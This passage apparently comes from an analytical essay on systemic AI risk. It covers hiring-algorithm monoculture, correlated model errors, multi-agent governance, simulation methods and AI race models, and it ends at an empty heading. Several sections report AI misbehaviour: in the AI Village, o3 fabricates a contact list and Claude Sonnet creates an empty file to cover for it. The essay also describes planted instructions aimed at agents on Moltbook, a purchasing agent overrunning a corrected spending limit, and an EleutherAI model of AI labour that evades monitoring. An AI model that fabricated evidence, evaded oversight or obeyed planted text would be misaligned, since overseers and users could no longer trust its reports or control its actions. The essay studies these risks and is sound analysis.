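Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, trace the theory to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who called the widespread use of similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". The term is an analogy with a field of near-identical crops that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out how shared hiring algorithms could make a labour market worse overall. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues showed that models built from shared components, such as the same training data, can produce the same outcomes for the same people.

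Four years later, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from a real vendor, pymetrics. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Every applicant played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like the employer's current staff. On average the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers rarely considered those further.

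Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were rejected from all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten. If every position had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figures would have been roughly 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Some of these repeated rejections occurred because 42 models each served more than one company. The vendor also reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year. Letting people replay the games might therefore help even if the models stayed the same.

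Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they could not say whether the rejections were wrong, since someone who would do badly in all ten jobs should be rejected for all ten. They compare their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that did not share one screening system. In that experiment, rejection everywhere was about as common as expected by chance. But the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and ten separate human recruiters would also tend to agree about the weakest, so the comparison can't show how much of the excess over chance came from sharing a vendor.

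When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so none was excluded entirely. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. In a more realistic simulation, in which applicants tried positions related to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

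The same records show that looking at a larger unit can also hide a problem. American regulators start to worry about discrimination when one racial group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's. Across all the vendor's positions, the selection rates were 52.5 per cent for Black applicants and 58.3 per cent for white applicants, which comfortably passes that test. But 10.6 per cent of individual positions failed it, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

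### Different models, similar mistakes

An employer that buys from a different company may still not avoid all this, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that many models had already answered and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

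Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Ten employers who each choose the best model available may therefore end up with ten models that make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical model by Raghavan that points the other way, in which a competitor can do better with a different model than with the most accurate one.

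Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a person monitoring such a system sees several agents agreeing confidently and takes this for corroboration. (The explainer attaches the 60 per cent figure to all of the more than 350 models, but it belongs only to the 71 on Helm.)

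Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent rankings the figure would have been 0.75 to the twentieth power, or 0.3 per cent, and with one shared model it would have been 75 per cent. Twenty perfect recruiters would also exclude 75 per cent, since they would all choose the same best quarter. A high rate of exclusion therefore does not, on its own, distinguish shared error from shared good judgement.

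Bone and colleagues tried to separate the two. They tested two versions of ten openly available models, the base model, which had only its initial training on large amounts of text, and the post-trained model, which its developer had trained further to be useful. Each version chose between two invented candidates at a time, across 76 occupations. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate.

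Base models excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates and post-trained models 17.3 per cent. Deciding by ten independent coin tosses would have excluded about 1 per cent. Most of the increase probably reflects better judgement, because the post-trained models' choices depended more on how well skills, job titles and degrees matched the vacancy. But eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, and the post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of older candidates compared with 14.5 per cent of younger ones. The candidates were short synthetic profiles, so the percentages may not apply to real recruitment.

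Kim and colleagues describe a theory by Peng and Garg in which monoculture benefits applicants on average, because firms still fill about the same number of jobs and the applicants they all want can choose among more offers. Even if applicants benefit on average, those whom no firm wants could be greatly harmed.

An employer cannot measure this harm from its own records, because it does not know who else rejected an applicant. A vendor with many clients can, and so could a regulator with access to the vendor's records. Bone and colleagues recommend standard audits of how closely firms' biases match, and suggest that firms train models on their own data instead of common public datasets. Bommasani and colleagues also point to a legal gap. American agencies can investigate discrimination by race, sex or age, but a person whom every employer rejects because of how she plays a game may not belong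 to a protected group.

### Who can apply a control

Companies can share a model without ever communicating, but AI agents from different organisations increasingly buy from one another, negotiate and exchange files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts such deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. It also identifies who can act on each kind of failure.

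| Who governs | Example of a failure | Who can apply which control |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation ("singular governance") | One agent's mistake passes through several others unnoticed | The organisation can check the final output against the original task |
| Several organisations under shared rules ("federated governance") | Agents use up a resource they all depend on | The members can agree on limits, and whoever runs the shared platform can enforce quotas |
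| Nobody in common ("open environments") | One agent poses as many and vouches for itself | Each organisation can restrict its own agents' dealings, but a reliable identity register needs collective action |

A company's system may belong further down the table than the company thinks. If the company builds a chatbot for human customers and a customer uses an AI agent to talk to it, the system now contains an agent that the company does not govern.

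One of the framework's constructed examples shows why the division is useful. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. Once the seller has accepted, the buyer cannot undo the deal on its own unless the marketplace has set a cooling-off period.

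Some failures are beyond the effective control of any single organisation. Reid and colleagues cite simulations called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or some other resource that renews itself if nobody takes too much. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. An organisation that told its own agents to hold back would lose out to those that did not, so Reid and colleagues look to enforced limits. One agent's restraint would do little to preserve the resource, which makes this case different from that of the employer who stops using a shared model.

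The framework is more useful for finding who could act than for deciding what to do first. It lists controls without ranking them, and many of the controls for open environments don't exist yet. It also sets aside cases where an organisation deliberately breaks the shared rules, which an investigator would want to consider early. Much of the framework concerns the future, since the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose, even internally.

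### What has happened so far

The non-profit organisation Sage runs a public experiment called the AI Village, in which agents built on models from several companies have their own computers and share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Each agent lost more than eight hours before a person stepped in. Sage eventually banned o3 after it had spread false information for months.

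Both kinds of analysis explain part of this. The ban was a sensible remedy, because without o3's invention there would have been nothing to look for. But the invention lasted because an empty file had the same standing in the shared store as a genuine one. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each file with its author and the evidence behind it, which is plausible, but nobody tested it in this case. The Village also shows that variety is a limited safeguard, since the error spread even though the agents came from different companies. It does not show what happens between organisations with conflicting interests, because one organisation ran everything.

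Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is closer to an open environment. In 72 hours, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in posts in the hope that agents reading them would obey, including 60 from one account. Other researchers traced the platform's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, so a large group of agents that agree with each other may represent very few people. The researchers observed only attempts to plant instructions. Reid and colleagues' description of such instructions spreading within hours through companies unconnected with Moltbook is a hypothetical scenario. Parts of it are realistic, since the security firm Zenity Labs has demonstrated that planted text can make an agent accept messages from an attacker.

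*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) relies mainly on existing literature and two original scenarios. In one, trading agents on an electricity grid follow each other into volatile markets or collude. In the other, agents in the welfare system end up scoring people, though nobody planned a scoring system. The scenarios are useful as a list of things to watch for, but they give no indication of how likely any of them is.

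Darius and colleagues call a risk systemic if it could harm a large part of society, and they concentrate on emergent risks. Their definitions leave out an important case, the ten employers who share a model. These employers do not interact, and anyone who knows they share the model can calculate the result, so an analyst who looked only for surprising interactions would miss it.

### Aligned agents and an unsafe whole

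Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Institutional AI* makes a stronger claim, that agents can be aligned one by one and still produce harm together. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. Each agent faithfully pursues the goal its owner gave it.
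2. No owner's goal covers the welfare of everyone affected.
3. The agents meet repeatedly, so what pays for each depends on what the others do.
4. They can settle into a pattern that harms outsiders, or even themselves, and that no agent gains by leaving.
5. Tests of each agent on its own do not reveal the pattern.

If all five steps hold, agents that pass every individual test can be unsafe together. The third and fourth steps are ordinary game theory, and the experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high support them. The fifth is usually right, but a tester who simulates the other agents may predict the pattern.

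The argument is weakest in its use of the word "aligned". In the first step it means doing what the owner wants, but *Institutional AI* also gives a broader definition, under which an aligned system respects the values of the people it affects. The agent in the example, which helps to overcharge customers, is not aligned under the broader definition, so the claim that aligned agents can cause harm holds only under the narrower one. The claim is still serious, because a company buying an agent will mostly want one that serves the company.

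*Institutional AI* also spends much of its argument on models that develop goals of their own or deceive their developers. Those are faults in individual agents, and better training or testing might correct them. Such faults do not support the claim that agents can produce bad outcomes together even when each one is sound.

Someone more optimistic about AI progress could reply that better agents would foresee the harm and avoid it. This is convincing for failures of competence. A more careful agent in the AI Village would have asked where the list came from, and the models of 2025 were much weaker than today's. The reply is also somewhat convincing when the harm would fall on the agents' own owners. Agents that can see a fishery collapsing have a reason to negotiate limits, provided they can trust each other to keep them.

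Foresight does less to prevent harm when the harm falls on someone else. An agent with a better model of its market may be better at keeping prices high. A hiring model that predicted the exclusion of certain applicants would have to recommend people it rated lower to prevent it, which its employer never asked for. It would also need information about what the other employers were using. Greater accuracy does reduce the harm. If the ten employers' shared model wrongly rejected 5 per cent of qualified applicants instead of 20 per cent, only that 5 per cent would be rejected everywhere. That is still a far larger share than if the employers used ten independent models with the higher error rate.

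To avoid such harms reliably, an agent would have to give weight to outsiders' interests and sometimes act against its owner's. Developers could try to build agents like that, but an owner whose competitors used more obedient ones would have a reason to switch. *Institutional AI* therefore proposes changing agents' incentives. Its "governance graph" sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed, so that following the rules becomes each agent's best choice while it is running.

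Such a scheme needs an operator. A company can run one for its own agents, and a marketplace can run one for its members, but penalties have little effect on an agent that can return under a new name. Websites once had a similar problem proving their identity, and a free service called Let's Encrypt largely solved it by issuing certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for AI agents, and nobody with both the standing and the money to create one.

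## Simulating individuals or simulating totals

An analyst can work out on paper how often ten employers will all reject the same applicant, because the employers do not react to one another. When people or companies do react, and their reactions build up over months, researchers usually turn to a computer model. In system dynamics, the modeller tracks totals, such as the number of companies using a product, and writes differential equations for how fast each total changes. In agent-based simulation, the modeller gives every individual its own characteristics, rules and contacts, lets the individuals interact, and adds up the results. (An "agent" here is any simulated individual and need not involve AI.)

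Agent-based simulation usually supports a system-level explanation, because the outcome comes from individuals' interaction and anyone following the same rules would produce it. It is easy to mistake for actor-level analysis because it contains individuals. It models the last arrow in Coleman's boat, from what individuals do to the large-scale result. An analyst can also change one agent and run the simulation again to see the effect, which isn't possible with an equation for totals because it doesn't represent individuals.

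### Spread through a crowd and around a ring

Suppose 1,000 companies could adopt a new AI product, and each hears about it only from companies that already use it. If I is the number of adopters and N is the number of companies, the simplest equation for the spread is:

dI/dt = βI(N − I)/N

The left side is the number of new adopters per month. Each adopter contacts β companies a month. A fraction (N − I)/N of those companies have not yet adopted, and all of them adopt once contacted. The equation contains two feedback loops. More adopters make more contacts, which speeds up growth, but they also leave fewer companies to persuade, which slows it.

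Take β = 1 and start with 10 adopters. The first month adds 10 × 990/1,000 = 9.9 companies, for a total of about 20. The second adds 19.9 × 980.1/1,000 = 19.5, for a total of about 39. The first row of the table continues this. (Shorter steps follow the equation more closely and give a faster rise, to about 600 by month 5, but the curve has the same S shape.)

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
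|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters, any company can contact any other | 10 | 20 | 39 | 77 | 275 | 724 | 994 |
| Adopters, companies contact only their neighbours | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

For the second row, the companies form a ring, and each divides its one monthly contact equally between its two neighbours. The ten original adopters are side by side. The eight in the middle contact only other adopters, so they add no new ones. The two end companies each make half their contacts with a non-adopter, and together they add one new adopter a month on average. Every company is as persuasive as before, but after nine months there are 19 adopters instead of 994.

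One long-distance contact could start a second cluster on the far side of the ring and double the rate of growth. An agent-based simulation can include such a contact, but the equation has no way to represent it.

### One epidemic, simulated both ways

Real contacts are neither perfectly mixed nor arranged in a ring. In *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, Rahmandad and Sterman (2008) simulated the same contagious disease with models of individuals and models of totals to measure how much the difference matters. They chose disease partly because innovations, rumours and financial panics spread in similar ways.

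They also had in mind a dispute among researchers about how to respond to a smallpox attack on a city. Results from a model built from equations supported vaccinating everyone, while results from two agent-based models supported tracing and vaccinating people's contacts. One of the agent-based teams attributed the disagreement to the equations' unrealistic assumption of perfect mixing. But when the equation modellers put that team's parameters into their own model, they closely reproduced the agent-based results, which suggests that the parameters mattered more than the type of model.

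Rahmandad and Sterman therefore kept the parameters the same. Their population of 200 people could be susceptible, exposed, infected or removed (recovered or dead), and at the start a contagious person would infect about four others on average. The equations tracked the four totals. The agent-based version followed each person through five kinds of network:

- fully connected, where anyone can meet anyone
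- random, where each person has about ten links to random others
- scale-free, where most people have few links and a few "hubs" have many
- small-world, where most links are local and a few are long-distance
- a lattice, which is a ring where each person meets only the five nearest people on each side.

They ran each network 1,000 times with identical people and 1,000 times with people who differed in how often they met others. The table compares the equations with the averages for identical people.

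| | Day of peak | Ill at peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 48 | 27.1% | 98% |
| Fully connected | 49.8 | 29.1% | 97% |
| Random | 52.8 | 26.5% | 92% |
| Scale-free | 60.6 | 24.6% | 92% |
| Small-world | 86.5 | 18.1% | 92% |
| Lattice | 84.4 | 9.3% | 65% |

The two methods agreed closely when contacts were well mixed and diverged as contacts became more clustered, because contagious people kept meeting the same neighbours, many of whom already had the disease. When people differed from one another, the sociable ones caught the disease early, which brought the peak forward, but they also recovered early, so fewer people caught it overall. In 2 to 7 per cent of the simulated outbreaks, the disease died out by chance before reaching a tenth of the population, which these equations cannot reproduce.

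Chance also made individual outbreaks vary widely. In the scale-free network with varied people, the average peak came on day 44, close to the equations' day 48, but the middle 95 per cent of outbreaks peaked anywhere between day 4 and day 75. A health official planning for such an outbreak would gain little from knowing which average was right. The equations' peak day fell within the simulations' 95 per cent range in all ten combinations of network and population. Their figure for illness at the peak fell within its range in six combinations, and their figure for total infections in only three.

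The timing of the peak also depends on how many people each smallpox case infects, which published estimates put at three to six. Varying the figure over that range moved the equations' peak between day 36 and day 64, a wider spread than the gap between the equations and the three better-mixed networks. The average peaks for the small-world network and the lattice fall outside even this spread, so an analyst who suspects strong clustering has reason to model it.

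Rahmandad and Sterman then treated the agent-based outbreaks as real data and adjusted the equations to fit them, as epidemiologists do. The fit was excellent, with a median R² of at least 0.985 in every condition, but some of the estimated parameters were badly wrong. For the lattice with identical people, the fitted equations typically implied that each case infected 1.6 others instead of 4.1, because they could reproduce the slow spread only with lower infectiousness. A model with the wrong mechanism can therefore match past totals closely and still mislead anyone who uses it to choose a policy.

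Rahmandad and Sterman tested one policy, cutting contacts as cases rise. In the equations, this reduced the share of people ever infected from 98 to 19 per cent. In the scale-free network, it spared 75 per cent of the population if people were identical and 59 per cent if they varied, so a quarantine of a certain cost would be worthwhile only in the first case. But the policy had a much larger effect than most changes of network. People may also cut their contacts out of fear, without any order, so Rahmandad and Sterman concluded that adding a missing feedback loop can matter more than simulating every individual. Modellers with limited time often have to choose between the two.

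### Oversight of AI as a contest between totals

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sets out an agenda for simulating the structural risks of AI. The agenda starts with an index of how fast AI is spreading, how far businesses and armed forces have integrated it, what policies govern it and how much people depend on it. The index would supply the starting conditions for an agent-based simulation of individuals, companies, malicious actors and states, and policymakers would play through the resulting scenarios in wargames. The paper also includes a causal loop diagram, often the first sketch of a system dynamics model. Its arrows show, for example, that racing to develop AI makes conflict more likely, but they don't show the size of the effect.

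Kilian proposed the simulation but did not run it. The index would depend heavily on judgment. For example, experts would have to convert one of its measures, the growth in press reports about military AI, to a common scale. Kilian warned that a simulation with too many agents and too much complexity stops being useful, and recommended aiming for general principles instead of a perfect copy of reality.

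In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a fully specified system dynamics model, written mainly by David Johnston. It covers the labour of building new AI systems as AI does more and more of that work. Some of the AI labour is "uncooperative", meaning that it makes future systems harder to oversee and passes the same tendency on to them. The model tracks whether the uncooperative share stays small.

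| Quantity | Meaning | Central starting value |
|---|---|---|
| q_u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% |
| q_c | Cooperative share of AI labour | 95% |
| q_h | Human labour, relative to AI labour | 5 |
| k | "Leakage", the rate at which cooperative AI and humans produce uncooperative AI by accident | 0.062 |
| k_uu | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
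| O_obs | Share of misbehaviour that monitoring catches | 50% |
| O_fix | Share of misbehaviour that developers can catch and fix | 28% |

The amount of new uncooperative labour is:

F_u = (1 − O_fix) × [k(q_c + q_h) + k_uu × q_u]

With the starting values, leakage is 0.062 × 5.95 = 0.369, and existing uncooperative labour reproduces another 0.05. Fixes remove 28 per cent of the sum, leaving 0.302. Total production is about 5.92, after a small deduction for work that safety filters destroy, so 5.1 per cent of new labour is uncooperative and the share hardly changes.

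Suppose AI labour grows until human labour is negligible and everything else stays the same. Leakage is then 0.059, reproduction is still 0.05, and 0.078 remains after fixes. Total production is only 0.98, so 8 per cent of new labour is uncooperative and the share rises. Humans make mistakes at the same rate as AI in this model, but their work dilutes the part that reproduces itself.

As the uncooperative share of AI labour rises, it reinforces its own growth. Uncooperative labour develops more ways to evade monitoring, and less cooperative labour is available to improve the monitors, so more uncooperative labour survives. Cooperative AI and humans slow this growth by finding and fixing problems. With the central values, the two effects balance when about 25 per cent of AI labour is uncooperative, and by then monitoring catches about a third of misbehaviour instead of half. EleutherAI treats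 any share above 10 per cent as high-risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The central path crosses the threshold roughly 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour. Because the model measures progress by the growth of AI labour and not in months, faster AI development would produce the same path in less time.

EleutherAI also drew the uncertain parameters at random many times, and 35 per cent of the resulting futures stayed below the line. Halving leakage, tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known problems about six times as fast would keep the central path below it. A rise in observed misbehaviour gives some warning. If the rate is higher than today when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of a good outcome falls from 35 to 29 per cent, and if it is no higher, the chance rises to 60 per cent. But a low rate is limited reassurance, because for every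 good path in the sample there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it.

The 25 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that all the misbehaviour now observed passes itself on to later systems. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become closer to the truth. If only a tenth of misbehaviour passed itself on, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 per cent. Other inputs are also close to guesses. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative labour is twice as effective at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, but has no strong reason to choose a factor of two over a factor of ten. Its suggestion that safety investment should roughly triple is therefore no more reliable than these estimates.

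Rahmandad and Sterman's results suggest a further weakness. The equations treat all AI labour as one well-mixed pool, but developers train separate models. An uncooperative tendency might stay within one company's models, like the adopters on the ring, unless other companies trained on their output. Differences within the pool could have the opposite effect, because uncooperative tendencies that spread more easily than others would make up more of the pool each generation. In the epidemic, the most sociable people recovered and dropped out, but a tendency in an AI system can persist until someone fixes it. EleutherAI recognises that such differences matter and suggests dividing the pool by how well each tendency spreads, which would add many parameters that nobody can yet estimate. When it let the rates of leakage and reproduction fluctuate over time, the proportion of safe futures fell from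 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent.

### Users, developers and regulators as language models

Other researchers start with the actors and give them incentives. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) assigned three language-model agents the roles of user, developer and regulator. The user decides whether to trust an AI system, the developer whether to follow safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them.

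If the user trusts the system, the developer earns 4 points by breaking the rules under a lenient regulator. This falls to 2.5 if a strict regulator catches it, while following the rules earns 3.5 under either regulator. The regulator also earns 4 when users adopt AI but loses 0.5 by being strict, so it does better by being lenient whenever developers comply.

Users can change this by trusting only systems overseen by a regulator with a reputation for strictness. A lenient regulator then earns nothing and a strict one earns 3.5, so regulators do better by being strict and developers do better by complying. This stops working if being strict takes 5 points from a regulator's payoff, because a strict regulator whose developers comply would then lose 1 point. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports that, in earlier work on this game, safe development also required users to base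 their trust on how effective regulators were.

The results depended on the language model. When trust was conditional in a single round, agents built on GPT-4o became more trusting and compliant, even when strict regulation was expensive and the theory predicts failure. With Mistral Large, users withheld trust, developers broke the rules and regulators were lenient, even when strict regulation was cheap. A government relying on GPT-4o would conclude that it should publish regulators' records, while one relying on Mistral Large would conclude that it should not. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators became less cooperative, while cooperation among Mistral Large's agents fell and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models' training data affected their choices.

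Each agent in this game represents the average of a whole population, so the simulation has no network and no differences between firms. In that respect, it is closer to an equation for totals than to Rahmandad and Sterman's simulation of 200 people. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) has many more agents, with 300 firms in 11 sectors, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop. It also includes a matching simulation in which firms follow fixed rules, so readers can see what the language model adds. But it uses only three random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance events in a run), which is too few to give a good estimate of how much the results vary by chance.

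Simulations with simpler agents can show that a mechanism is possible. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated firms that learn by trial and error how close they can go to a legal limit. Rules precise enough for a computer to apply led to a larger share of conduct near the limit than ambiguous rules did (41.1% compared with 36.7%). All 2.88 million rows of data from the simulation follow from its assumptions about how firms learn, so they are not evidence that real firms behave this way.

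### What could prove a model wrong

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that simulations are valuable for revealing unintended consequences, not for predicting. This is a reasonable defence of a model used to generate ideas, but a model used to support a recommendation, such as tripling the effort spent on monitoring, should first pass a test that could have shown it to be wrong.

One of EleutherAI's predictions is that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same old model, and scores in successive reports from Anthropic do tend to rise in this way. This is weak support, because anyone who expected audits to improve would have predicted it. A harder test is the prediction that, if safety efforts do not change, the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upwards as AI takes over more of its own development. A flat trend would count against the central version of the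 model. Companies will probably change their safety efforts, so a fair test also needs a record of what they did. EleutherAI recommends that developers preserve old models and the settings they worked in, so that later auditors can estimate how much earlier ones missed.

Totals alone are not enough to test an agent-based model, because a modeller who can adjust dozens of rules can usually match the totals. Testing also requires data on who deals with whom and how individuals respond when conditions change. For AI, much of this data is private, including which German petrol stations share a supplier of pricing software. A regulator could help by announcing a new rule in advance and asking modellers to predict which firms would change their behaviour, and how.

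If language models simulate the actors, the modeller also has to show that they behave like the people or organisations they represent. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that simulated groups drift towards consensus where real people would keep disagreeing, which is a serious fault in a simulation of politics. It also introduces a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, arranged by date, which researchers can use to test whether agents playing separate stakeholders forecast official outcomes better than a single prompt that considers all the stakeholders together. The test is fair only for outcomes that were not in the language model's training data.

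*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI providers, funders and a regulator. It checks its own design for six known threats to validity, including agents that can guess the hypothesis and agents whose backgrounds are too alike. This check can find faults in the design, but it cannot show that a real regulator would act like the simulated one. The regulator's audits were also advisory in every reported run, so the results cannot show what binding audits would do.

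Researchers disagree about how far to trust simulated people. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) argues that language models can simulate human behaviour in structured, aggregate settings if carefully validated, and that they should support decision-makers without replacing them. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) is more restrictive and opposes simulating any population without its participation.

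Institutions are harder to imitate than individuals. A regulator has a budget, staff, legal duties and procedures. Procedure alone can reverse a decision, as it did for the three-member committee deciding whether to release a hospital's AI system. A prompt that tells a language model to act as a strict regulator leaves all of this out. GPT-4o and Mistral Large reached opposite results in the same game, so neither is a sound basis for predicting how a real regulator would respond to a new law.

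Imitation is not a problem when the actors being studied are themselves language models. In the pricing experiments with GPT-4, the simulated sellers used the kind of software that a real shop might use, so the experiments did not have to assume that GPT-4 behaved like a human manager.

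## The race between frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers react to one another, but the best-known model of their rivalry is simple enough to solve on paper. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions.

### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad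 as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The n teams are then in identical positions, so in equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also runs an extra risk of ε whenever it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

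s = µ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. A high µ makes the race safer because skill then mostly decides who wins, so teams gain little by skimping on precautions.

If the teams know everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the capability gap, ∆, between the top two. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − ∆. Doing so is worth at most s − ∆ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than ∆/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

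The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always helps, and extra teams usually do harm. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

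Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities instead make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible, because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot make agreements, whereas developers who want to sustain an agreement have to be able to see whether the others are keeping it. Letting rivals inspect one another could therefore reduce the danger if they have an agreement, but increase it if they do not.

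### Two developers and a rule for both

A smaller example shows what a rule can do. Two developers, A and B, can each wait for safety tests or rush. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if the winner waited and 40 per cent if it rushed. A developer that rushes always beats one that waits, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 points, coming second 20 and a disaster 0. These numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.8.

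| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 54, B 54 | A 12, B 60 |
| A rushes | A 60, B 12 | A 36, B 36 |

If both wait, for example, each has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and an average prize of 60, for an expected payoff of 54. As with the two shops setting prices, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each has an expected payoff of 36 instead of 54.

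If a law fined any developer 30 points for rushing, a developer that rushed would get 30 points if the other waited and 6 if the other rushed. Waiting would bring 54 and 12 respectively, so both would wait. Neither would pay the fine, each would be 18 points better off than before, and the chance of disaster would fall from 40 to 10 per cent. If the law applied only to A, then A would wait, B would rush and win, and the chance of disaster would still be 40 per cent. A fine of 10 points on both would work only if they trusted each other to wait. Rushing would then bring 50 points against a developer that waits, which is less than the 54 from waiting, but 26 against one that rushes, which is more than the 12 from waiting.

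Changing the prize could also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to developers that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If winning were worth 70 points and coming second 50, rushing while the other developer waited would bring only 42. But if both were already rushing, neither would have a reason to stop alone.

The example assumes that an authority can define rushing and detect it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people in Washington and San Francisco talk about "pacing" AI without knowing what it means or how anyone would enforce it. The example also assumes that rushing is bad for society, but whether it is depends on the size of the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) therefore separates the conditions under which developers skip precautions from those under which society is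 worse off when they do.

Models like this derive a result about the system from what each actor wants and can do, which is the last arrow in Coleman's terms. Here the result is a 40 per cent risk that neither developer wanted. It would be the same if a new chief executive took over A with the same payoffs. But some of the payoffs may depend on the person rather than the position. Investors and customers largely determine how much winning is worth, while enmity may be the personal attitude of whoever is in charge. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this complication by giving every team the same level of enmity.

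*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the structural reading some support. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. Risk attitudes alone could not explain the results. However, the participants were playing a game and had no staff, shareholders or legal duties to consider.

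### Pledges and proposals in 2026

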